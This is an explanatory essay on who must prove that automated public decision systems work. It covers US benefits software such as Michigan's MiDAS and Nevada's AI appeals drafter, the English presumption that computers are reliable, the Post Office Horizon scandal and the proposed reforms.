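# Burden of proof and accountability in automated public-sector decisions

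## What an automated public decision is, and what it means to bear the burden of proof

Public bodies use software to calculate benefit payments, pick out claims that may be fraudulent, score people for risk and supply evidence in court. An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score, flag or calculation that an official relies on. The deploying authority is the public body that chooses to use the system, whoever built it. When the software is wrong, a person who had no say in that choice can lose income or face an accusation of fraud. It therefore matters who bears the burden of proof, that is, whether the authority must show that the system works or the person must show that it failed.

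The definition is deliberately broad. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, likewise covers software that makes a decision outright, recommends one, summarizes a file or matches data from other sources. A flag on an official's screen can be the reason a family's claim stalls, even if the official makes the final decision, as authorities commonly say in response to criticism.

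### Calculations, scores and drafted rulings

Some systems apply a fixed rule, such as the Ombudsman's example of software that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. The same facts always give the same answer, and anyone who has the formula can check the result by hand. But the agency using a fixed rule may not understand it. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care under Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and thousands of residents lost hours. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued the state, says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked. He eventually worked it out himself.

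A risk score ranks cases by how likely they are to contain a problem. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) reports that Nevada spent about $1 million on a product from the software company SAS that scores possible errors in the state's food-assistance caseload, so that workers can review the most likely errors first. Such a score is an estimate, which can be accurate for a group of similar households but wrong about a particular household.

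A language model, software that generates text, can draft the decision itself. Nevada's employment agency bought a Google-run tool for appeals over unemployment benefits. A referee still holds the hearing, and the tool then processes the documents and the relevant state law and writes a ruling for the referee to sign. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, officials expected the tool to write a draft in five minutes and a person to check it in ten to thirty, while a person takes between ten minutes and several hours to write one. In trials on old appeals, the tool cited the wrong Nevada law and missed some of the documents, but the agency's director said both problems were fixed. The agency has since put the tool into service, and claimants cannot opt out, according to a critical opinion column, The Nevada Independent's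 *Wrong answers, faster*.

Many products mix these kinds. Michigan's case reader for food assistance, MiCARA, combines AI with rules-based indicators to find inconsistencies before staff approve a case. The state told States Newsroom that MiCARA runs on Google's Vertex AI platform (*Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026).

### Why benefits agencies are buying now

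Tax, policing, immigration and child-protection agencies use automated tools. In the United States in 2026, the clearest push to automate comes from food assistance. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program supports roughly 36 million people, and the federal government has historically paid the full cost of the benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending law, most states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of that cost. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent. Blake cites an estimate by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, that 35 states could owe a share.

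West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the SAS product that Nevada uses and expects to have it fully running by early 2027. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) reports that Florida's legislature set aside $4 million and that the state's benefits department signed a contract for machine-learning review on September 11. In an interview for TVW's *DSHS and the Future of Service Delivery* (2026), Washington State's social services secretary, Angela Ramirez, proposes a pilot to select which cases staff examine, with staff still deciding eligibility. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on the first steps of unemployment claims.

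There is little evidence so far that the tools work, and Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls them untested. Michigan officials reported 17,500 reviews in three months and $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 per case reviewed. They have not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly. Florida's preliminary error rate rose from 14.49 percent through March to 14.61 percent through May, but this was before the September contract, so the rise is not evidence about the tool. WLRN presents it as a sign that the legislature's effort backfired.

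The error rate is an odd target because it counts overpayments and underpayments, most of them unintentional, but leaves out eligible people whom the state wrongly turned away. A state could lower its error rate while denying benefits to more eligible families.

### One dispute, from accusation to hearing

A hypothetical case makes the legal terms easier to follow. Dana earns $12,000 between January and June, loses her job, and draws food assistance from July to December, truthfully reporting no wages. The authority's software spreads her pay for the year evenly over twelve months, which puts $1,000 into every month, including the six when she earned nothing. The authority accuses her of hiding income and demands its money back. Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a fraud-detection system called MiDAS in 2013. According to an advocacy group cited by States Newsroom, it averaged people's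 income in much this way when it should have used individual paychecks.

Burden of proof is the duty to establish a disputed point, and the party that carries it loses if it fails to do so. In Dana's case, the disputed point is whether she had wages after June. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she keeps the money when the authority carries the burden and repays it when she does. Nearly the same thing happened in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a U.S. Supreme Court case in which a disabled boy's parents disputed the schooling his district offered. The hearing judge thought the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a higher court moved the burden to the district, the same judge called the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. An appeals court then put the burden back on the parents, and the Supreme Court agreed, applying the ordinary rule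 that the party seeking relief bears the burden.

Justice O'Connor, writing for the Court, thought that very few cases would be so finely balanced. That is a fair point about trials in general, but in disputes over software the evidence is more likely to be missing. According to Black's Law Dictionary, as quoted in New York State Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, the party with the burden also loses when there is no evidence on a question or the answer is too difficult to find. If the authority cannot explain how its software reached a figure, and Dana has no way to find out, the missing explanation counts against whichever of them has the burden. The order of events also matters under the ordinary rule. An authority that needs a hearing before it can recover money is the party seeking relief, so it has the burden. If it may stop payments at once and leave Dana to appeal, she becomes the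 party seeking relief and has the burden, unless a statute provides otherwise.

The burden of proof includes a lesser duty, the burden of producing some evidence. The authority might meet it with a printout of Dana's averaged wages, and Dana would then have to respond with evidence of her own, such as her payslips. This duty can pass back and forth during a case, but the same party still loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

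Benefits law can treat a claim as a shared investigation rather than a contest. *Kerr v Department for Social Development*, decided by the House of Lords in 2004, concerned Thomas Kerr's claim in Northern Ireland for help with the cost of his brother's funeral. His entitlement depended on whether his surviving brother and sister received certain benefits, which he did not know because the family had not spoken for twenty years. The department could have looked this up using their names and dates of birth, but it never asked him for them. A tribunal put the burden of proof on Kerr and refused the claim, but the Lords decided for him. Lady Hale described claims as shared investigations, in which ignorance should generally count against the side that did not do all it reasonably could to dispel it. On that approach, Dana would have to say when her employer paid her, and the authority would have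 to find out what its software had done with the totals.

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. Civil courts usually require that a claim be more likely true than not, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Michigan applies a standard between these two when it alleges deliberate cheating on food assistance. The department must prove intent by "clear and convincing evidence", which a hearing decision by the State of Michigan (2015) explains as evidence that produces a clear and firm belief that the allegation is true. An averaged wage figure might persuade someone that Dana was probably overpaid, but it is very weak evidence that she lied.

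A rebuttable presumption is a rule that something is taken as true until someone produces evidence against it. Until 1999, anyone in England who relied on computer evidence had to prove that the computer was working properly. Parliament then repealed the requirement, and a presumption that computer evidence is correct took its place, as Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* recounts. Presumptions spare people from having to prove the obvious, and a minister defended this one as "rebuttable if there is evidence to the contrary". Under such a rule, the authority in Dana's case could rely on its printout until she produced evidence against it. Her payslips would probably be enough. A claimant paid in cash, with no payslips, would have to look for the fault in the software, and the records of how it works belong to the authority.

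### Proof about the system and proof about the person

System-level proof is evidence that a system is reliable across the cases it handles, while case-level proof is evidence that a particular decision about one person is right. Suppose 95 of every 100 claimants earn the same amount every month. Averaging gives the correct monthly figure for all 95, so an authority that tested the software on a fair sample could truthfully report that it was right 95 percent of the time. Dana is one of the other five, and the test result is not evidence that she had wages in August.

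Conversely, a system can fail badly even though some of its individual findings could be proved. Michigan accused more than 40,000 people of misrepresentation in the first two years of MiDAS, and a later state review of 22,000 fraud findings concluded that 93 percent did not involve fraud. The other 1,500 or so presumably did, and an investigator with payroll records might have proved any one of them.

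Nevada's appeals tool has to pass each kind of check. Its contract required a 90 percent success rate, measured by whether state workers judged its decisions correct. The referee who signs the decision is supposed to catch the remaining errors, but can do so only by going back to the evidence. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, warned that reviewers could place too much trust in the tool's answer.

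Four terms describe how a system goes wrong. A false positive is a person wrongly flagged, as Dana was. A false negative is a person the system should have flagged but did not, such as a claimant who really did conceal a job. Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct, including those for people who were not flagged. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly, such as the 93 percent in the MiDAS review. Because few claimants commit fraud, a system can have high accuracy even when most of its accusations are false.

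### Before use, during a dispute, after harm

Authorities can be asked for proof before a system handles its first real claim. Because there are no individual decisions to examine yet, the evidence has to be about the system as a whole. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has asked the state what evidence it has that its food-assistance tool works, whether the tool makes more errors on applications that are complicated or come from second-language speakers, and whether the state obtained federal approval first, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). Under the Australian guide, agencies should test their rules, assess the risks and prepare a way to find and repair errors, with more scrutiny where a decision could do serious harm. Nevada's agency delayed its appeals tool because the tool was not accurate enough.

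Once a person disputes a decision, the proof that matters is proof about that person's case. US law sometimes requires this proof before any dispute. Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, an agency that finds a discrepancy through a covered matching program must verify the information before it cuts or refuses federal benefits, and must let the person contest it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* explains. If Dana's wage data had come from such a program, the agency would have had to check it before stopping her payments.

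The person suing for compensation after harm has occurred is usually the one who suffered the loss, so the ordinary rule from *Schaffer* puts the burden of proof on them. Michigan residents brought several lawsuits over MiDAS, including the class action *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, and won repayments and damages in settlements years after the accusations.

The burden of proof can fall on different parties at different stages. Michigan had to prove deliberate cheating to a demanding standard at a hearing, but it has not published how often the software that now helps select files for further review flags them wrongly.

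People who disagree about where the burden of proof belongs mostly hold one of four views. Some would presume that a system works until someone produces evidence of a fault. Others would require the deploying authority to show that the system is reliable, because the authority chose it and holds the records. A third group would require only that the system do better than the officials or procedure it replaces. A fourth argues that accuracy is not enough, because a named person or body must still be accountable for each decision, which means explaining it to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

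## The view that a system is presumed to work until someone shows a fault

English criminal courts have taken this view of computer evidence since 2000. Its defenders accept that computers fail, but argue that proving each one sound would take far more effort than the faults found would justify, and that anyone with a real reason to doubt a computer's evidence can still challenge it.

### Why courts presume that machines work

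Courts applied this presumption to simpler devices before they applied it to computers. In *Nicholas v Penny* (1950), an English court held that magistrates could convict a driver on the reading of an untested speedometer in a police car. In *Tingle Jacobs v Kennedy* (1964), which arose from a collision at traffic lights, Lord Denning said that courts should presume a device in public use works unless there is evidence to the contrary. Speedometers and traffic lights nearly always work, and the people who use them every day notice when they fail. Calling an engineer to vouch for each one would lengthen trials and rarely change a verdict.

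Requiring proof that a system works would create much more work if the rule covered computers. Computer evidence now appears in many prosecutions for fraud and serious sexual offences, and in the very large number of driving cases, according to the Ministry of Justice's *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change the law. In April 2024 a minister told the House of Lords that "almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent", and that changing the burden of proof could therefore impede prosecutors. Baroness Kidron quotes the passage in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, and replies that evidence so pervasive should not be above the law. But the minister's point about volume stands, because any extra work required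 for computer evidence would be required in almost every criminal case.

Public bodies also benefit from a presumption that official acts were carried out properly. In *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court said that courts presume officials have properly discharged their duties unless there is clear evidence otherwise. An authority that had to prove it had acted properly before every tax bill or benefit notice took effect could do little else. A defender of this view would apply the same presumption to software's output if the authority bought the software through the usual procedures and its staff use it as instructed.

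The presumption is also meant to be easy to displace. Mason explains in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that the threshold is low in principle. Once the defence has crossed it, the prosecution must prove to the criminal standard that the evidence is reliable. If trials work this way, an innocent defendant loses nothing by the rule, and courts don't have to require proof of the obvious in other cases. Whether the rule is fair to innocent defendants therefore depends on what courts accept as evidence of a fault and whether those defendants can get it.

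### From section 69 to the common-law presumption

England first had the opposite rule. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a statement in a computer-produced document was inadmissible in criminal proceedings unless the party relying on it could show that there were no reasonable grounds to think misuse of the computer had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the relevant time, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy.

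Courts required little proof that a system was working. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the prosecution relied on till rolls that showed no record of a purchase. The House of Lords held that a store detective who knew how the tills were supposed to work could testify that they were working properly, and that prosecutors would rarely need an expert.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded that section 69 served "no useful purpose". It thought that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by mistakes in data entry, which the section did little to address. A party with a printout from somebody else's computer might be unable to prove how that computer had been running. The section was also inconsistent, since it covered a printout put before the court but not an expert opinion based on the same printout. As systems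 grew larger and more connected, fewer witnesses could honestly certify them.

The Commission saw that the main danger in its own proposal was that a defendant with no knowledge of the machine could hardly be expected to find evidence of a malfunction. It answered that courts might accept very little evidence as enough to rebut the presumption where the defendant could not be expected to produce more, and that nobody would be convicted merely for failing to produce evidence that was out of reach. The Commission believed that "such a regime would work fairly", and most of the people it consulted agreed. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing published on Bentham's Gaze by critics of the presumption, quotes these passages at length.

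Parliament repealed section 69 in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999 without replacing it. Since the repeal took effect in 2000, the common-law presumption about "mechanical instruments" has applied instead, and the Law Commission expected it to cover computers. The Civil Evidence Act 1995 had already removed a similar statutory test in civil cases.

A speedometer does one thing, and a faulty one is usually wrong on every journey, but accounting software can handle millions of transactions correctly and fail only when a particular sequence of events occurs. As Bentham's Gaze points out, the wrong result can look exactly like normal behaviour. The Commission's view that computer errors are mostly either obvious or caused by people was therefore an assumption, and the failures of Horizon disproved it and did great harm.

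### What Horizon got wrong

Horizon is the accounting system that Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. The technology company Fujitsu built and ran it. Sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run the branches, entered each sale, payment and delivery of cash. At the end of each accounting period, Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the sub-postmaster counted less, the Post Office expected them to pay the difference, called a shortfall.

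One defect in Horizon could create a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015 the branch at Dalmellington in Scotland sent £8,000 in cash to a smaller outlet. When a user there recorded the delivery, the screen did not close as it should have, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the same £8,000 again. Horizon recorded four deliveries totalling £32,000, so the outlet appeared to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 duplicates of this kind over about five years.

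The Post Office had spotted and corrected most of those duplicates, and this was the core of its defence of Horizon. It argued that any large system has bugs and that a robust one has checks that catch them. That is a reasonable standard for a system as a whole, but correcting other errors does not help a sub-postmaster facing one that was never corrected.

The defence also leaves out how cases reach a prosecutor. Suppose that 10,000 branches each close their accounts twelve times a year, which makes 120,000 sets of accounts. A bug creates a large false shortfall in one set in 10,000, or 12 in all, and real theft accounts for another 12. Horizon would be correct for 99.99 percent of the accounts, but investigators look only at the 24 shortfalls, and half of those are false. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any system that produces an accusation only when something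 looks wrong. Most machines work most of the time, which is a good reason to trust an ordinary printout but a much weaker reason to trust one that investigators selected because it shows a loss.

### What a sub-postmaster had to show

To rebut the presumption, a sub-postmaster had to point to some sign that Horizon itself was at fault. Sub-postmasters could recount the cash, print the reports available on the branch terminal and call a helpline. Fujitsu held the evidence that would have mattered: a Known Error Log of defects and workarounds, support tickets on individual incidents, and a detailed audit record of what each terminal had done. The Post Office could request audit data from Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters generally did not know that the error log existed, and Bentham's Gaze notes that people cannot ask for records if they do not know which ones might reveal an error.

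One early dispute suggests how much difference records could make. The Post Office sued Julie Wolstenholme, who ran the branch at Cleveleys in Lancashire. In 2003 Jason Coyne, a computer expert both sides agreed on, examined the helpdesk's record of her calls and reported that many of her problems lay in the system. The Post Office settled, so no court ruled on the question and other sub-postmasters learned nothing from the case.

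In early 2004, the Post Office's Horizon accounting system showed shortfalls of about £25,000 over a few months at Lee Castleton's branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire. Castleton telephoned the helpline 91 times and said that the system was at fault. The Post Office sued him for the money, and by the time the case reached the High Court he could not afford a lawyer. In *Post Office Ltd v Castleton* (2007), the judge held that because Castleton had signed off the branch's accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. A Fujitsu specialist testified that she had found no sign of a system problem, and the judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly and that the losses were real. Castleton had to repay the money and pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, and he went bankrupt.

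This was a civil claim, so section 69 would not have applied even before its repeal, and the burden fell on Castleton because of his signature rather than the presumption about machines. As under the presumption, he had to prove a fault. Fujitsu held the evidence he needed, and the court treated his lack of evidence as proof that there was no fault.

The Post Office prosecuted Seema Misra for stealing about £74,000 from her branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, and she was tried in 2010. She had an expert who could describe ways Horizon might have produced the shortfall, but without fuller records he could not show that any of them had happened. Days before the trial, the Post Office's lawyers received a Fujitsu report on a newly found Horizon bug and did not pass it to the defence. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining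 access to justice in a digital age* attributes the failure to a faulty system combined with a legal rule that prevented a fair trial. By the Law Commission's standard, given that Misra could not get the records, her expert's account of plausible faults should have been enough to make the prosecution prove that Horizon worked.

### The High Court's findings in 2019

The records reached court only through a group action by more than 500 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster. In the judgment on the software, *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6: Horizon Issues)*, in December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could create apparent shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so on numerous occasions. He found that the version used from 2000 to 2010 was not remotely robust and that its successor also had serious defects. He judged only the version introduced in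 2017 more favourably. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to "maintaining that the earth is flat".

The judgment let the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, send an unprecedented number of convictions back to the appeal courts. In *Hamilton v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them at once.

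Published totals for the scandal differ because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1,000 | People wrongly prosecuted | Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal* |
| "Hundreds" | Sub-postmasters wrongly convicted | Ministry of Justice |
| More than 70 | Convictions that appeal courts had quashed at the time of writing | Bentham's Gaze |
| About 100 | Sub-postmasters whom the Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted over benefit fraud | Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) |

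The figure of about 700 often reported in the press refers to cases the Post Office brought itself. The count of more than 70 quashed convictions is out of date, because Parliament quashed most of the rest together in the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024. Neither figure includes the many sub-postmasters who repaid false shortfalls and never went to court. They partly explain why more than 14,000 people have received compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

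### Was the presumption to blame, or disclosure?

Some legal scholars defend the presumption by arguing that proper disclosure would have prevented the Post Office convictions without any change to the law of evidence. A prosecutor in England must give the defence any material that might reasonably be thought to undermine the prosecution or assist the accused. The Post Office held, or could have obtained, records of Horizon's defects and did not hand them over. With those records, the scholars argue, defendants could have rebutted the presumption. They add that returning to section 69 would merely replace a presumption that the computer is right with a presumption that it is wrong.

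*Hamilton* gives this argument a good deal of support. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew, failures so serious that the prosecutions were an affront to the conscience of the court. The Cleveleys case also supports it, since the Post Office settled after an expert saw some of the records.

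But in the same judgment, the court also said that the Post Office, by insisting that Horizon was reliable, "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof". It acted as though defendants had to prove that no money was missing. A presumption that computers work makes that attitude easy to hold. A prosecutor who believes the system is sound sees no reason to search for defects and treats bug reports as technical matters irrelevant to the case. Those reports may then go undisclosed, because the duty to disclose depends on the prosecutor recognising what is relevant.

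The defence can ask a court to order disclosure, but under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 it needs reasonable cause to believe that the prosecutor has the material. This is difficult to show for a log the defence has never heard of. Many sub-postmasters also pleaded guilty, often to false accounting after the Post Office offered to drop a charge of theft, so nobody tested the evidence against them.

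The wrongful convictions probably depended on both inadequate disclosure and the presumption that Horizon worked. With full disclosure, many defendants could have rebutted the presumption even under a strict test. If the Post Office had been required to prove that Horizon worked, its lawyers would have had to ask Fujitsu the questions they avoided. Placing the burden of proof on the prosecution has the practical advantage that the party that must act loses the case if it does not.

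Disclosure may also be getting harder to rely on. The average fraud case now contains more than 4 million documents, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, and in July 2026 the government accepted recommendations to let police use AI to sort and summarise material. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box*, a practitioner's commentary, objects that a document's importance to the defence may be clear only in the context of the whole case, and that the choices built into a commercial tool are difficult to examine. If software decides which records of a faulty system are relevant, the defendant has to question that software as well as the system itself.

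Section 69 would not have given defendants much protection either. Before Horizon, some branches used an accounting program called Capture, between 1992 and 2000. Lloyd reports that the consulting firm Kroll concluded in 2024 that Capture was also likely to have been faulty. Prosecutors brought Capture cases while section 69 was still in force, and one sub-postmaster, Patricia Owen, was found guilty in 1998. The rule did not prevent these cases because, after *Shephard*, a witness who knew how the system was meant to work could say in good faith that it was working.

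### The attempt to change the law in 2025 and 2026

The Ministry of Justice ran its call for evidence from January 21 to April 15, 2025. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of an automated fraud detector. The reform would exclude text messages, photographs, breathalyser readings and data extracted from phones, on the grounds that a device merely captures or records them. This limit is broadly sensible, since a reinstated section 69 would now cover every email. It is harder to defend for breathalysers, which calculate a result from a sensor reading and so are more like small pieces of software than like photographs.

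Some respondents wanted neither of the old rules. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, described both section 69 and the presumption as out of date. An earlier proposal in Bentham's Gaze set out a middle course, in which the party relying on computer evidence would not have to prove anything about it until the other side challenged it on reasonable grounds. That party would then produce documents that any well-run system already has, including its list of known bugs, its audit reports and its records of how staff handled errors and changes. The court would order a fuller examination only if these documents revealed poor management, too many bugs or a relevant error. In Castleton's case, the initial disclosure would have included the Known Error Log.

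In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed Amendment 61 to the Victims and Courts Bill, which would simply have reinstated section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The law reform charity JUSTICE briefed peers on the amendment and argued in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) that AI and deepfakes made the issue more pressing.

By March she had replaced it with Amendment 21, which would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Court rules would have had to give a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence.

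This answers most of the objection about clogged courts, because a routine printout would be admitted unchallenged. It is weakest in the second situation. A judge in 2007 who believed Horizon was sound could have decided that no reasonable challenge was possible, and a defendant who pleaded guilty would never have raised one.

Support in the Lords crossed party lines. Lord Keen, speaking for the Conservative opposition, said that the need to remove the presumption was now clear and complained that the call for evidence was almost a year old, according to Parallel Parliament. In the transcript published by Westminster Brief, another supporter of the amendment asked how a person harmed by a glitch could make a case without access to the system that produced it. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, called the amendment "extremely important" but preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure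 Rules, which govern how criminal courts conduct cases. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer and long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, had gained the same impression of her position when he met her. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on March 10, 2026, saying that much would depend on the detail of the rules and of guidance to prosecutors.

### France, Germany and India

In the debate, Lord Arbuthnot attacked the claim that courts could not cope without the presumption. Parallel Parliament reproduces his account of a letter from Levitt comparing other countries. French courts want proof that digital evidence is reliable and that nobody has altered it. German courts rely on a system's output only if the system has passed formal tests. India has a strict statutory procedure for authenticating evidence. All three are more restrictive than England, he said, and their criminal courts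 "have not ground to a halt".

That is good evidence against the most alarming prediction, but the three rules do not all guard against the same thing. India's current evidence statute, the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam 2023, calls for a certificate that includes a hash value, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. *How Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam Has Transformed Digital Evidence* (Saxena, 2026) rejects the common criticism that the statute merely renames colonial law. A hash gives excellent protection against tampering but none against bugs, because a file recording a false shortfall would still have a valid hash. The certificate also covers the computer's operation, as section 69 did, so it has the same limits as the store detective's testimony.

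The German model, best known from speed cameras, is more interesting for automated public decisions. German courts accept a reading without a fresh expert report if the device has official approval and a valid calibration, and the operator followed the instructions. The driver must then point to a specific reason to doubt it. This too is a presumption, but it applies only to devices that have been tested beforehand. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court added that drivers are in principle entitled to see measurement data that the authority holds outside the case file, so that they can look for such a reason. Horizon had no such independent approval, and defendants had no such access to its data. It is less certain that the method would work for a large accounting system that changes every few weeks, since a speed camera does one job and an approved model stays the same for years.

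### What has changed since March 2026

On May 1, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked correctly, according to its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026). That is a strong objection to section 69 and Amendment 61, but it barely applies to Amendment 21 or the two-stage proposal, under which proof becomes necessary only after a challenge. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate.

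The draft deals only with hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it states, and is meant to encourage compliance with conditions already in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Under section 129 of that Act, if a computer's output depends on information that a person supplied, the prosecution must prove that the information was accurate. In a Horizon case, this would cover the figures a cashier typed in, but not Horizon's error in turning one delivery into four. The section also expressly leaves the presumption about mechanical devices unchanged. Lord Arbuthnot seems to have foreseen the gap, because he had asked Levitt for rules on the admissibility of computer evidence as well as on hearsay.

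Court rules may not be able to do more. In June, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law, according to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026). The presumption about computers is also common law, so the same reasoning suggests that removing it would take a statute or a decision of the higher courts. The amendments the committee signed at that meeting, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), took effect in October and left the part of the rules on hearsay unchanged. Another minister, Lord Stockwood, has said that work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. In the United States, the Advisory Committee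 on Evidence Rules also put off action on a proposed rule for AI evidence in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot finally asked the minister whether she would also pursue a change to the civil rules. Castleton lost his business in a civil court. A person who disputes a benefit overpayment usually goes to a tribunal, where neither the draft hearsay rules nor a criminal prosecutor's duty of disclosure applies.

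## The view that the authority using the system must show it is reliable

Someone who disputes a benefits decision usually has no technical expert and no easy way to get the software's error logs. People who hold this view would therefore require the authority to show that its system is reliable before relying on the output. In Dana's case, the authority would have to show that spreading her pay evenly over the year was a sound way to work out her monthly earnings.

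### Choice, knowledge, capacity and incentive

The simplest argument is that the authority chose the software and keeps whatever the software saves, while Dana had no say and cannot take her claim to another agency. But the authority also chose its caseworkers, and it doesn't have to prove that each one is reliable before they decide claims. Coming federal charges for payment errors may also limit how freely it chooses software. The authority's choice is a good reason to make it pay for harm the software causes, but a weaker reason to make it prove beforehand that the software is reliable.

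An argument based on who holds the information fits the burden of proof better. Courts have long recognised that it can be unfair to make someone prove facts that only the opponent knows. The parents in *Schaffer v. Weast* relied on this principle, and the Supreme Court agreed that school districts have an advantage in information. But it left the burden on the parents because federal law already let them see their child's records and obtain an independent expert evaluation, in some cases at public expense. On that reasoning, the burden might fairly stay with the claimant if the authority opened its records and paid for an expert, but benefits claimants rarely get either.

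Sometimes the authority understands the software no better than the claimant does, as in Arkansas, where the state's staff could not explain their own home-care algorithm. The vendor may also treat the design as a trade secret. But an authority can refuse to sign a contract that does not give it test results and access to the records, which a claimant cannot do. The argument therefore depends on who can get the evidence, even if the authority does not have it yet.

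The authority can also usually fix a fault with less work than claimants can. Suppose a bad rule wrongly flags 5,000 people, and each spends ten hours finding payslips and attending a hearing. That is 50,000 hours in total, and each successful appeal corrects only one case. A programmer and a tester might find and correct the rule in 500 hours. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party who can prevent a loss at least expense the cheapest cost avoider. When a fault repeats across thousands of cases, that party is almost always the authority. For a misspelled name or a missing payslip, the claimant is more likely to be that party. This is a reason to have the authority answer for the method and the claimant supply the personal facts.

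Finally, an authority may not look for errors unless something forces it to. In 2021 researchers made 2,000 calls to government offices and found that fewer than 40 percent of those to state unemployment agencies reached a live person. No comprehensive official system was tracking this figure. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which reviews a random sample of recorded calls and reports that about 90 percent of its answers on tax law are correct.

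The IRS example supports the claim that agencies need pressure, but the pressure came from Congress rather than from a burden of proof. Congress took a close interest, and its auditors repeatedly checked the agency's figures. Regular outside audits might therefore provide the same pressure. A burden of proof works even when no legislator is interested, but it takes effect only when somebody brings a dispute, and many sub-postmasters simply repaid the false shortfalls that Horizon reported.

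### Evaluation as a legal duty

Ho and three co-authors, one of whom led work on modernising unemployment insurance at the US Department of Labor, argue that American law already obliges agencies to evaluate AI tools, although no statute contains a general requirement to do so. They rely on three bodies of law.

The Constitution forbids the government from taking property without due process of law, and courts treat benefits that a person already receives as a kind of property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh three things in deciding how much procedure is due: the person's interest, the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away and how much extra safeguards would help, and the government's interest, including cost. Ho and colleagues concentrate on the risk of error. An agency that has never measured how often its software is wrong does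 not know that risk, so nobody can weigh the three factors properly. Appeals do not solve this problem, because they correct the cases of people who appeal and probably do little for accuracy elsewhere.

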